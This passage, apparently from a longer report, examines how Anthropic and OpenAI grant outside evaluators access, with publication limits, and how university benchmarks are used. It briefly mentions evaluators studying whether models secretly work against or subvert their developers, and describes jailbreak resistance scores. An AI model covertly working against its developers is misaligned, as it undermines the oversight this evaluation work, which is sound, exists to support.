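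Negotiations were difficult because information about a model's risks can also be a trade secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from unnamed sources, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it sought to approve the full text of reports.

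Anthropic then announced its main arrangement on October 15, and OpenAI announced its own on November 16. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, nonprofit | Six people with office space and roughly the internal access of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
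| Anthropic | SecureBio, biosecurity nonprofit | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Details unsettled at the announcement |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with possible redactions |
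| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality of alignment tests | No results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's staff |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest in the table. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Some earlier terms were much weaker. In June, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

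According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its scheme to the supervision of large banks, which have government examiners working inside them. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier lab, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

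Faculty raises a different problem because Anthropic pays it for evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's parent company, Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI's scheme drew more criticism, mainly because it offers less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive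 conversation with them, so an employee who wants to report a problem privately is unlikely to use that route.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

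OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The short projects could still produce useful results. Apollo, for example, gets saved model copies and training data that no university has, so that it can test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. But the projects are limited to questions agreed with the company, so they are much narrower than a general audit.

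None of the evaluators is a university, and neither is Hugging Face, with which Anthropic is also in talks. The terms probably explain part of this. A doctoral student needs results for a thesis and can't easily let them depend on what a company decides to redact, while METR can put six people in an office and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR's August 2026 funding update). A university group with its own grant would be more independent of Anthropic than Accenture is, so a lack of independence doesn't explain why universities are absent.

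### People who move between the two

Even without joint papers, researchers carry knowledge between universities and companies by changing jobs. Strauss and colleagues observe that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. Nicholas Carlini was at Berkeley when he helped break the defences that hid their gradients. By the 2024 workshop, where he described extracting training data from models, he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

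The movement of researchers between universities and companies spreads good methods, but it can also make outside criticism harder. A doctoral student who hopes to work at a company has a reason to soften criticism of it, and a university that loses its best supervisors to companies will train fewer independent researchers. Both effects are hard to measure from published papers.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Several people had recently left such companies, including David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

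The best objection to Bengio's advice is that someone has to be inside a company to notice problems and stop releases. OpenAI's researchers discovered that Astra was doing poor work, and the company's safety staff found the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. If everyone who cared most about safety had left, the company might have missed both problems. A researcher who moves to a typical university also loses access to unreleased models and gets about four GPUs.

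That objection works only if managers listen to the people who stay. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was apparently that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Bengio's advice seems sound for someone whose warnings have no effect or whose research would work as well on open models, but it is much less convincing for someone who can delay a dangerous release.

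### University tests in company reports

System cards provide some evidence of which university methods companies use. One such method is StrongREJECT, a benchmark that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere released in 2024. It scores a jailbreak by how specific and convincing the harmful reply is, because some earlier tests had counted vague or useless replies as successes.

OpenAI tests its own models with StrongREJECT. eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* reports the results OpenAI published online in May 2025. The models scored between 0.23 and 0.85 on StrongREJECT and between 0.90 and 1.00 on a set of jailbreaks written by people, with higher scores meaning better resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI says these evaluations also appear in its system cards and are one factor in its release decisions.

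eWeek concludes that the models are generally robust against manual attacks. That goes too far, because a fixed set of old prompts can't show what a skilled person would do with a new one. The university benchmark was more informative here, since it still separated the models when the human-written set hardly did.

The second example is BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that researchers at New York University introduced in 2021. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported BBQ results in system cards. But Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning test does, so a company can adopt a university's benchmark and still learn little about what it is meant to measure.

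Heavy use by companies can also change a benchmark. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project in which users compare two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. It measures preference rather than safety, but companies came to rely on it before releasing models. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* describes a 2025 study which found that companies could test several versions privately before release. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. A company with that much data can tune its models to voters' preferences, and a university that wants to check the resulting score has far less data.
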